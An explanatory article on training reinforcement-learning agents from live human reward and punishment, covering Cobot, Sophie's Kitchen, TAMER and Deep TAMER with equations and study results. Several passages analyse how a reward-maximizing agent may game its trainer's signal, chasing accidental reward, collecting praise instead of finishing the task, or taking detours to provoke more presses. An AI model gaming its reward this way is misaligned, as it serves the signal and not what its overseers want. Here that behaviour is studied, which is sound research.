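# Training agents with live human reward and punishment: methods, failures and what replaced them

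## How a person can train an agent by reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical scores for the results. Usually a programmed function computes the score, such as points in a game or minus one for every second a robot takes. In one variant, a person supplies the scores instead, by watching the program or robot act and pressing a key for approval or disapproval. The learner adjusts its behaviour in response. Researchers tried this on dog-shaped robots and a chat-room character around 2000. A descendant of the method, in which people rate answers or pick the better of two, now helps train chat assistants.

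In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small web jobs, to teach a simulated robot called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. Kermitbot moved one cell about every 800 milliseconds, and the shortest route took 19 moves. The slash key gave reward and made the screen flash blue, while the "z" key gave punishment and made it flash red. The software recorded each press as +1 or −1. Workers weren't told these values, only that rapid presses made a stronger signal and that a slight delay did no harm. They could choose whether to reward every sensible step or only reaching the water.

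The person pressing the keys is the trainer. The key presses are human reward, and punishment is negative human reward. The robot is the agent. Its state is the cell it stands in, its actions are the four moves, and its policy is the rule for picking an action in each state. Reward from a programmed function is called environment reward, and Kermitbot received none.

A standard reinforcement learner looks further than the next reward. It maximizes the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

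G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the trainer gives a single reward of 1, on the last of the 19 moves. At the first move, that reward is worth 0.83 if γ is 0.99, 0.15 if γ is 0.9, and less than 0.002 if γ is 0.7. At γ = 0 it is worth nothing, because the agent values only the next reward; researchers call such an agent myopic. The effect of γ also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone mention a controller for a prosthetic arm with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13 per cent of its value.

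Two functions hold the agent's expectations. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state-value function V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows its policy straight away. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Advantage measures an action against what the agent currently does, so it shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose the environment gives a reward of −1 for every move, and γ is 1. From a certain cell, Kermitbot's current policy takes 30 moves to reach the water, so V is −30. An untried move leads to a cell from which the same policy needs only 15 more, so Q for that move is −16 and its advantage is +14. Once the robot adopts the move, V rises to −16 and the move's advantage falls to 0.

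Finally, tasks can be episodic or continuing. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or fails, and later rewards don't count towards what it did before then. A continuing task has no such endpoint. Knox and Stone built Kermitbot's maze both ways. In the continuing version, the robot was put back at the start when it reached the water, and presses during the next trip still counted, after discounting, towards moves on the previous one.

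### Why use a reward button at all

Programmed reward requires someone who can define good behaviour in code, and many people who know what they want from a robot cannot do that. Knox and Stone (2009) argued for human reward largely on these grounds in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, which introduced TAMER, an agent that predicts its trainer's approval. A lay trainer could teach whatever behaviour they preferred and change the target partway through. Knox and Stone also expected learning to need fewer trials, which matters when trials are expensive, as when a car learning to drive might hit barriers. They hoped that agents with trainers would manage tasks too complex for agents learning alone, but did not test this.

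Training by reward requires less of the trainer than demonstrating a task or giving advice. To demonstrate a task, a person has to be able to do it, and few people can fly a helicopter or steer a robot with a dozen joints, though most can tell a good flight from a bad one. Advice such as "when this happens, do that" carries more information than a button press, but in 2009 most advice-taking systems needed it in a programming or scripting language. Trainers also sometimes see that the agent did badly without knowing why, which makes it hard to give advice.

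Human reward can also help with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which earlier actions a signal refers to. If a program scores only the end of a game, the learner has to work out which of a thousand moves mattered. A person who considers a move's distant consequences can recognize a blunder at once and press the key within a second or two. This makes the learner's task much easier, but only if trainers judge moves by their consequences, rather than pressing "reward" to encourage the robot.

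### Shaping, clickers and robot dogs

Much of this literature calls the procedure "shaping", a word with two senses. Animal trainers use it for B. F. Skinner's technique of reinforcing a rough approximation of the desired behaviour, then only closer approximations, until the animal performs the behaviour itself. In reinforcement learning, it more often means adding extra reward to the environment reward, so that the learner maximizes their combination. Knox and Stone used the word in the animal trainers' sense and kept human reward separate from environment reward.

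The earliest button-trained agents also drew on animal training. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning (1997)* describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks through successive approximation, starting from a stock of innate behaviours. A few years later, several groups turned to clicker training, which dog trainers use. The trainer first pairs a click with a treat some 20 to 50 times, until the dog gets excited at the sound alone. To teach a clockwise spin, the trainer then clicks for the slightest turn of the head to the right, and later only for a turn of the body. The dog gets the treat when it completes the circle, and the trainer adds the command word last.

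Kaplan and Oudeyer, in the patent *Training of autonomous robots*, applied clicker training to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. They had first tried waiting for the robot to sit on its own and then saying "sit", but it had so many behaviours that the wait was too long. With clicker training, the word "good" replaced the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaced the treat. When AIBO heard "good", it tried behaviours close to the one it had just performed. The designers defined "close" with a map of the robot's behaviours, based either on features such as posture and the body part involved or on how likely the robot was to pass from one behaviour to another. When AIBO heard "Bravo", it stored the behaviour and linked it to the command that followed.

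The robot used "good" to decide where to search and "Bravo" to decide when to stop, rather than treating them as rewards and maximizing their sum. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, Blumberg and colleagues trained an animated dog in a similar way; it learned to treat sounds as cues and to put together new actions from its range of motion. As Knox and Stone complained, neither the robotic nor the animated dogs were tested against an explicit measure of performance, and it remained unclear whether the methods would work on anything other than pose sequences.

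### Cobot and its users

Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual house where several hundred people talked, joked and acted things out by typing verbs. It provides the best early record of an agent taking reward from a crowd over months. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*) gave it nine actions to take unprompted: staying silent, four ways of raising a topic, two versions of a local word game called a roll call, a remark on the mood of the room, and introducing two users to each other. It acted once every few minutes. Any user could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Each signal applied to the most recent action and then, through standard reinforcement learning, to earlier ones. Knox and Stone later learned from Isbell that Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, whereas designers using programmed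 reward rarely go below 0.9.

People wanted different things from Cobot, so it learned a separate value function for each user and chose its actions by mixing the policies for the users in the room. This also kept one enthusiastic trainer from determining its behaviour for everyone.

From May to October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) found in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more. The learned policy stayed close to random choice for most users, except for a few devoted trainers whom the researchers called "parents". One of them, User M, responded to 594 actions and loved roll calls, which Cobot's policy for M came to choose with probability 0.99. User S preferred remarks on the mood of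 the room, which Cobot's policy for S chose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. When M came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted visibly towards M's taste.

Yet the average reward fell over the five months, which would count as failure in most reinforcement learning experiments. Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations. One was that LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a joke that delighted them in May could irritate them by August. The other was that users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it did what they liked. As evidence for the second, the researchers cited M and S, who gave less and less feedback even as Cobot's policies came to match their preferences. Their behavior fits that explanation, but they may also have got bored with training, and nobody could rerun the experiment to find out. Either way, the amount of reward was a poor guide to how well Cobot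 was doing.

Cobot's success with M was also easy to achieve, because M wanted roll calls more or less regardless of what else was going on. Cobot had to learn this preference but hardly had to plan. A robot that has to make 19 correct moves in a row is a harder test of whether human reward can replace environment reward.

### What the agent maximizes and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone distinguish two objectives, which diverged in Cobot's case. The task objective is what the trainer wants, such as Kermitbot reaching the water quickly. The agent has no access to it. The learning objective, which the designer chooses, is the quantity that the agent's algorithm maximizes, such as the discounted sum of presses. Many agents in Knox and Stone's experiments did very well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective.

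In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise designers who program a reward to reward the result they want and leave the method to the agent. A trainer who rewards every step down the corridor that leads to water is dictating the method. If the agent then tries to maximize its total reward, reaching the water is only one way to collect reward and may not be the best, especially as trainers tend to give more reward than punishment.

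The designer's main choice is the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0 the agent does whatever it expects to earn immediate approval. This makes the learning problem much simpler, but the trainer has to micromanage, because button presses can convey only which move to make, not the goal. With γ near 1 the trainer can convey the goal itself, so the agent can find a shorter route than the trainer knew, or a way around a blocked corridor. But it will also pursue any other source of reward that the trainer has created by accident. Knox and Stone think designers should choose a setting that suits the way people actually give reward, rather than count on people to adapt to the setting.

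That choice depends on what a press of the reward key means. A single press just after Kermitbot turns left at a junction can mean at least four things.

- It is a reward. The +1 enters the return, and the agent looks for behaviour that will bring in as much of the same as possible. Cobot worked this way.
- It is a label on an action: left is right at this junction. The trainer has already thought about the consequences, so the agent has nothing to add up. Knox and Stone took this view in 2009, and *Policy Shaping* also treats feedback as labels on the policy, in place of reward.
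- It is a comment on the current policy. The turn was better than what the robot usually does there, which makes the press a rough report of the advantage. The same turn may earn nothing next week.
- It is evidence of the target policy, the behaviour the trainer has in mind. The agent asks which target would make a person press that key at that moment, and revises its guess.

The four readings differ in how they treat the trainer's silence once training works. Suppose Kermitbot now walks straight to the water and the trainer, content, stops pressing. An agent that accumulates reward no longer receives any, so any detour that gets the trainer pressing again looks like an improvement. If the presses were labels, the earlier ones remain valid, provided the designer does not score silence as zero. Knox and Stone's 2009 algorithm skips the update when no signal arrives, since the trainer may have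 stopped watching. If the presses were comments on the current policy, silence is expected, because a move the robot always makes has an advantage of zero. An agent that tries to infer the target policy has to account for the trainer's habits, because silence suggests a mistake if the trainer rewards every good move and approval if the trainer only ever punishes.

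## Sophie's Kitchen: what people do with a reward button

Most early researchers decided in advance what a trainer's signal would mean and assumed trainers would use it that way. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption in their 2006 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, and logged every reward.

Sophie, the robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. The robot can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use one object on another. It can hold only one thing at a time. It has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One sequence that works takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available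 in each. Some mistakes count as disasters. If Sophie puts the eggs in the oven, for example, the program gives a reward of −1 and sends the robot back to the start.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The learning rate, α, was 0.3, so each update closed 30 per cent of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. If all the estimates are 0 and the trainer sends a reward of 1 when Sophie picks up the bowl, the value of picking up the bowl in that state rises to 0.3. A second reward of 1 raises it to 0.51 if nothing else has changed. This example leaves out a programmed penalty of 0.04 in every state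 except the goal, which encouraged short sequences. Sophie chose at random among the actions whose values were close to the highest.

The discount factor was 0.75, so low that a trainer who rewarded only the finished cake would have given the early steps almost no signal.

Trainers sent rewards with the mouse. Dragging up made a green bar, dragging down made a red one, and releasing the button sent a value between −1 and 1. Sophie kept working while they did this. A trainer could also click on an object first to mark the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm ignored this label, which the researchers had included to see how people would use it.

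They told the participants that the messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do. People trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake she could then bake alone. All but one succeeded. As a group, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

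### Rewards for actions not yet taken

Reinforcement learning assumes that a reward refers to something that has already happened, but many of Sophie's trainers used object rewards to point out what the robot should do next. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of these rewards were for the object Sophie had last used.

The researchers looked at positive rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf Sophie was facing, because these could be interpreted only one way. The robot had done nothing with the object that deserved praise, so the reward had to mean "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 people gave such rewards, and well over half gave them often. In interviews, many said they had been trying to direct Sophie's attention, and some added that it "didn't seem to work".

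Using a reward to suggest the next action could not have worked, because Q-learning credits the action that came before the reward. Suppose Sophie puts the spoon back on the shelf unused, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends a reward, meaning "now take this". The algorithm raises the value of putting the spoon back. Only one of the four readings of a key press in the previous section can account for such a signal, the one that treats the key press as evidence of the behaviour the trainer has in mind.

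The interface may have encouraged people to give rewards in anticipation, since clicking on an object is much like pointing at it. Ordinary rewards had no label, so it is impossible to tell from the logs how often people gave those in anticipation too.

In the next version of the game, the researchers let people give guidance separately from reward. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it. Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action, and if a square appeared, it chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Rewards still updated the Q-values. In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) first tested this by training 20 agents herself on a simplified task, ten with guidance and ten without. She gave one reward or punishment after every action in both conditions, so only the guidance differed. Guidance cut the average number of actions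 needed from 152 to 93.

Thomaz then compared ordinary players who had the guidance channel with others who could only give feedback:

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

All four differences were statistically significant. They show that untrained people can use such a channel well, but not that Sophie had become better at interpreting reward. When the robot faces a full shelf, a click on the flour rules out picking up the other four objects, so the trainer does part of the exploring. That is still a considerable gain for a robot that might break something while it explores.

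Another solution is to keep one signal and let it apply to what the agent is about to do as well as what it has done. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER, the approval-predicting agent from 2009, that works this way. Its designers used it to teach a humanoid robot called Nexi to navigate. A trainer can punish a dangerous action before the robot takes it, so the robot can learn without having the accident.

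### Why trainers reward more than they punish

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards that people gave Sophie were positive. Most people gave more reward than punishment even in the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that Sophie earned more praise as she got better at baking. These results were the first measurement of what later researchers called reward positivity, which can lead a reward-maximizing agent to keep collecting praise instead of finishing the task.

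It is hard to tell how far 69.8 per cent departs from a fair assessment, because nobody scored Sophie's actions independently and a clumsy robot can still do many sensible things, such as picking up the flour. Some of the positive rewards were also guidance. A person who rewards the empty bowl to get Sophie to pick it up adds to the positive count without praising anything the robot has done, so the first finding may account for part of the second.

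The researchers proposed two explanations, one of which was that people treated Sophie as a social being that needed motivation and may have felt bad about punishing it. Several participants said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback.

Trainers may also have given up on punishment because it appeared to do nothing. When a trainer punishes a Q-learner, the value of the action falls, but the effect shows only when the robot returns to the same state, which may take a long time. Rewards have no immediate effect either, but people don't expect a visible reaction to praise, whereas they expect a learner to stop or change course when they say "no".

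The data rule out progress as the whole explanation, but they do not show whether people favoured reward because they wanted to encourage the agent or because punishment seemed useless. The interviews support encouragement, though they record what people said about their motives afterwards. There is also evidence that the same participants abandoned a signal when it seemed useless, since many tried object rewards early on and had dropped them by the last quarter. If they gave up on punishment in the same way, its share should start higher and then fall. The researchers published the balance only for the first quarter and the whole session, which could miss the fall because a quarter of a session is long enough for someone to try punishment, see no reaction and stop. The first few signals from each trainer would be more informative. Both explanations could also be true, of different people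 or of the same person.

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005), an earlier report on the same experiment, describes a test of the encouragement idea. Thomaz and Breazeal had added a separate channel for motivation, so that a trainer could send "Doing good Sophie!" without implying that the last action was right. If encouragement had been inflating the ordinary rewards, the new channel should make them more balanced. The report describes that study as still under way.

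To address the second explanation, the researchers made Sophie react to punishment. After a signal below −0.25, the robot lowered the value of its last action as usual and then reversed the action if it could, putting down what it had picked up or turning back the way it had come. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl. Thomaz compared this "undo" version with the original in a study of 97 online players. With undo, the average number of failures fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first success fell from 209 to 165. The total number of actions needed to learn the task fell by 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

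Undo therefore made training safer and probably somewhat faster. The researchers had also hoped it would balance reward and punishment, but the published comparison covers failures, actions and states visited, not the share of positive reward. The better results do not show that trainers punished more, because undoing a mistake helps the agent however often they punish.

The design rests on a different view of punishment. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that negative feedback concerns both the past action and what should happen next. Sophie treated it as a signal to go back, while Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot in the same laboratory, treated it as a sign that the task was unfinished. If the teacher said "not quite" after Leonardo had demonstrated a task, the robot waited for the teacher to lead it through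 the missing steps, then stored the corrected version as a new example. The right response depends on the mistake. Sophie should put back an object it picked up by mistake, but a robot that has switched on two lights out of three should carry on.

In a more recent experiment that bears on the social explanation, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) tested whether people judge a cute robot more leniently. Fourteen participants watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy and pressed "p" for positive or "n" for negative. A tablet on the robot displayed a face with either large, low-set eyes or small, higher-set eyes. Each person saw two successes and two failures with each face. Participants rated the large-eyed face as clearly cuter, and the average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 with that face and 1.71 with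 the small-eyed one. Some participants encouraged the robot aloud or remarked that it was "trying his best".

The robot was a recording, so it did not react to praise or criticism, whichever face it had. A difference in responsiveness therefore cannot explain the gap. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.061, one-tailed), and with 14 people it could easily be chance. If it is real, it favours the social account, but it shows only that social feeling can increase the bias and leaves open whether people would punish more if the robot reacted.

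### How trainers adjust to the learner

People gave more feedback as a session went on, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less, as Cobot's users had. Trainers averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and the rate rose through the first three quarters, until many people were sending about one reward for every action. Participants said they had started giving more feedback when they realized it was helping. Several described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of Q-learning, in which the robot explores more or less at random and the results become visible only when it starts the task again.

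The researchers concluded that people form a mental model of the learner and change their teaching to suit it. The decline in object rewards fits this well, because trainers had correctly worked out that clicking on an object made no difference. The rise in ordinary rewards is more ambiguous, because someone who praises good actions and ignores most bad ones will send more rewards as the robot improves, without changing their method. The result is compatible with Cobot's, since Sophie's trainers were paid according to the robot's score and took part in a single session, while Cobot's users were amusing themselves over several months.

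Whatever the cause, the timing does not suit Q-learning well, because Q-learning benefits most from reward early on, when the robot knows least. The researchers therefore let trainers see what the learner was unsure about. Before each action, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of the actions it rated about equally good. It looked at only one object when it rated one action clearly highest, and from object to object when it was uncertain. Later experimenters extended this approach with agents that display what they have learned.

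Thomaz put this version online and compared players who had guidance and gaze with players who had guidance alone. She counted Sophie as uncertain when three or more actions were about equally good, and as fairly certain when three or fewer were. Players with gaze gave 48 per cent of their guidance when Sophie was uncertain, compared with 36 per cent for players without it. They gave 79 per cent when Sophie was fairly certain, compared with 85 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant on one-tailed tests. The percentages for each group add up to more than 100 because cases with exactly three such actions count in both classes.

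Thomaz took this as evidence that trainers understood the glances and matched their help to the robot's needs. But Sophie also paused for longer when uncertain, because each glance took a second, whereas the version without gaze always waited the same amount of time. Some of the extra guidance may have come because people had more time to give it. A version that paused for as long while staring straight ahead would have separated the two effects.

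## TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's approval

Thomaz gave Sophie new ways to receive help and a new reaction to punishment, but the robot still tried to accumulate reward. Knox and Stone (2008) dropped that goal in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent learns from the trainer's key presses to predict how much approval each action would earn in each state. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, without considering approval it might earn later.

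Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent cannot observe this function directly, so it builds a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), from the signals it receives. The simplest way to do this is to take Sophie's Q-learning rule and set the discount factor to 0. The value of the next state drops out, the trainer's signal h replaces r, and what remains is

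Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

Suppose the model predicts an approval of 0.4 for turning left at a junction, and the trainer gives a reward of 1. The error is 0.6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction rises to 0.46. Knox and Stone published instructions for converting Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, in much the same way.

A table with one entry for each state and action is no use in a game like Tetris, where the same board rarely appears twice. TAMER therefore uses supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. Each action the trainer rates becomes an example, with a list of numerical features describing the state and action as the input and the trainer's signal as the label. In the early experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of the features, and TAMER adjusted the weights after each new signal to reduce the error. Praise for one Tetris placement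 therefore raises the predictions for similar placements on other boards.

The model has to predict reward from both the state and the action. When the researchers tried to predict it from the state alone, the agent learned nothing appreciable. That approach would have required the trainer's signals to rank every state correctly, whereas a model of states and actions only has to predict the highest reward for the best action in each state.

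### Why the agent does not plan

A TAMER agent does not need to plan ahead because it relies on trainers to judge moves by their long-term consequences. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argued in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that trainers do this. For example, someone watching a game of checkers might punish a move that loses no pieces but will lead to trouble.

Suppose a robot can go through a left or right door, then makes one more move before the task ends. The trainer's approval is 0.8 for the left door and 0.5 for the right. No move beyond the left door earns anything, while the best move beyond the right door earns 1. With γ at 0.75, as in Sophie's Kitchen, the right door is worth 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 and the left only 0.8, so a robot that adds up rewards goes right. A TAMER agent goes left because it compares only the approval for each door. If the trainer preferred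 the left door because of what lay behind it, TAMER has chosen correctly and the other robot has counted the consequences twice. But if the trainer was only praising the robot for lining itself up neatly with the doorway, TAMER has led it to a place where it can earn nothing more.

Treating signals as labels also removes some of the trouble with reward positivity. The agent picks the right action as long as its predictions are in the right order:

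Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

Under TAMER, a generous trainer who gives 3 for good moves and 1 for bad ones describes the same policy as a strict trainer who gives 1 and −1. An agent that accumulates reward would respond very differently to the two trainers, because the generous one rewards it even for bad moves.

Knox and colleagues offered the claim about long-term judgement as a conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with another conjecture in the same paper. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, as animal trainers do when they shape behaviour. Such a trainer rewards improvement, so the feedback depends on the agent's recent performance as well as on the action. As evidence that real trainers do this, Knox and colleagues cited the decline in the feedback Cobot received, which has other explanations.

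TAMER adjusts to a trainer's rising standards by updating its model after every signal, so that new signals gradually override old ones. This works only where the trainer gets another chance to comment on the same sort of action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses a different approach, COACH, which treats each signal as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to a standard.

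### Sharing out a late signal

In Tetris, a trainer has time to judge each placement while the next piece falls. In faster tasks, the agent has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses the key, so the program has to estimate which of the agent's actions the trainer was judging.

Knox and Stone start from a probability density f(x), which describes how likely a trainer is to respond after a delay of x seconds. If a time step began t₁ seconds before the signal and ended t₀ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the signal was a response to that step:

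c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁

For the Mountain Car task, in which a simulated car has to climb out of a valley, each step lasted about 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, since people cannot react in less than about 0.2 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, the four latest steps receive these shares:

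| Step | Time before the signal | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
| One before | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two before | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three before | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Each share is the overlap divided by the window's length, 0.4 seconds, and the shares add up to 1. The program multiplies each step's features by its share, adds the results and uses the sum as a single training example, with the trainer's signal as its label. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the four steps has its own weight, all the weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. A reward of 1 then leaves the latest step's weight at 0 and raises the other three by 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375.

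Some of that credit inevitably goes to actions the trainer had no opinion about. If the car switched from accelerating left to accelerating right 0.3 seconds before the press, a reward meant for the switch gives 75% of the credit to the earlier leftward push. Repeated signals can correct this, because the steps around the switch fall in different parts of the window each time. The calculation also assumes that each signal is about a single action. Knox and Stone expected this assumption to be wrong at times but thought the harm would be small, since the credit is spread over several steps.

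### Silence and exploration

The 2009 algorithm skips its update when no signal arrives, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback without changing the agent's policy. But the trainer also cannot criticize an action by withholding reward.

Knox and Stone made the opposite choice in the agent they later used for Kermitbot. Every action starts with a label of 0, and the program adds a share of any signals that follow, so an action the trainer ignores counts as worth nothing. This suits a trainer who rewards good actions and ignores bad ones, but a satisfied trainer who stops giving signals will slowly erase what the agent has learned, unless they can switch learning off.

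Reinforcement learners usually take some actions at random to find out whether anything better is available. Most TAMER agents are greedy, meaning they always take the action with the highest predicted approval. The trainer can still make them explore. If the agent keeps turning left and the trainer keeps punishing it, the predicted approval for turning left eventually falls below that for some other action, and the agent tries that one. Knox and Stone accept that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

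The agent may also fail to learn if the trainer rewards too freely. Suppose all the predictions start at 0 and the trainer rewards a mediocre first attempt. The agent now has a positive prediction for that action and zeros for the alternatives, so it repeats the action until someone punishes it or similar experience changes the other predictions. Frequent rewards can therefore keep the agent from trying every action, though they would not spoil the order of its predictions once it had. The instructions for Tetris trainers addressed this problem by suggesting that a trainer who was not seeing a desired move should punish more often and reward less until it appeared, then reward it heavily.

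A greedy agent can also give up on an action too soon. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal found they had to pull their robot's predictions towards zero so that one or two harsh punishments early on would not make it avoid a useful action completely.

### Fast learning in Tetris

The Tetris agent chose a final placement for each piece rather than steering it as it fell. A subroutine listed the possible placements, and the agent compared the board before and after each one. It described the board with 22 features, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of covered holes. The trainer could press "p" or "n" several times to make a signal stronger. The signal for one placement took effect only after the agent had chosen the next, so the agent could repeat a mistake once before the punishment registered.

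Nine people trained agents, five of them experienced in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. None of them knew what features the agent used or how it learned. By the third game their agents were clearing a mean of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game score:

| Learning method | Mean lines at game 3 | Best mean lines | Games needed for best |
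|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are both forms of policy search, which tests many complete sets of weights and builds new sets from the best. Neither had learned anything by game 100, but in the end they cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER. One other program, an alternative form of the relational learner, came close to TAMER's early speed, clearing about 42 lines in its third game. By the fifth game it had lost that skill, and its designers rejected it.

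Some of the policy-search programs used similar features and the same kind of weighted sum, so neither can explain TAMER's low peak performance on its own. Knox and Stone suspected that the agent's way of adjusting its weights, by a fixed fraction of the error after each signal, contributed. They also suggested that a weighted sum might be able to represent an excellent policy but not a trainer's rewards. A policy only has to rank the placements correctly, while TAMER learns to predict the size of each signal, and improving those predictions can make the ranking worse.

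Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. They may have been right, but the experiment can't show whether the agent was limited by its model or by the trainers' patience or skill. A person might also struggle to tell which of two good placements would still matter several thousand lines later.

The Tetris result is also weak evidence that trainers judge long-term effects, though Knox and colleagues thought it supported this. A placement that leaves a covered hole looks bad immediately, so a trainer who never thought more than one piece ahead could still give useful signals.

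### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a better test in this respect, because the right action often takes the car away from its goal. The car's engine is too weak for it to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth between two slopes to build speed. A trainer who rewarded every movement towards the goal would teach the car to get stuck.

Nineteen people each trained three agents, the first as practice, for 20 episodes per agent. Knox and Stone compared the second and third agents with two versions of Sarsa, which learned from an environment reward of −1 for every time step. They had tuned one version to perform best over its first 3 episodes and the other over its first 20, using at least 50 rounds of adjustments to its settings.

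On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the Sarsa version tuned for 3 episodes throughout the run. They also beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Over the whole run, they spent less total time reaching the goal than either Sarsa version. Results varied considerably with the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

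These comparisons count the agent's practice but not the trainer's. The written instructions told trainers to drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly optimal run looked like, and to pay attention to when it should change direction. So the Mountain Car results show that people who already know a good policy can pass it on quickly by pressing two keys. They are weaker evidence on whether an untrained observer would recognize the value of driving away from the goal.

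The instructions also warned trainers not to give feedback on something that had not happened yet. Many of Sophie's trainers had done that, and TAMER's credit assignment would have assigned such feedback to the wrong actions. Knox and Stone's method fits human feedback better than Sophie's did, but they also asked trainers to adapt their feedback to it.

They concluded that TAMER agents learn a good policy in very few trials, but that a well-tuned agent learning from environment reward eventually does better. They proposed using human reward early and environment reward for fine-tuning.

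### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

TAMER's early agents relied on a designer to choose informative features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent that could learn from the screen image, which in their experiment was two successive frames of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers. A weighted sum of pixels is a poor predictor of the trainer's approval because the brightness of one pixel means little without the pixels around it, so they replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network.

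A network that size would normally need far more examples than a person can supply in one sitting. Before any trainer took part, the researchers collected frames from random play and used them to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each image and the other reconstructs it. They kept the compressing network, which reduced the screen to 100 numbers, and froze its 76,035 parameters. Human feedback then had to train only the roughly 2,000 parameters of a small network on top, which had two layers of 16 units and one output for each action.

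Warnell and colleagues also reused each signal many times. The program stored it with all the recent actions it might refer to and returned to this store for an update every 10 time steps, as well as updating whenever a new signal arrived. Since trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, most updates came from old feedback. For each stored action, the network tried to reduce the loss

w[Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

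where w is the probability that the signal referred to that action. Unlike the 2009 method, which fits one prediction to a blend of several steps, this compares each action's own prediction with the full signal and uses w to decide how much the error matters.

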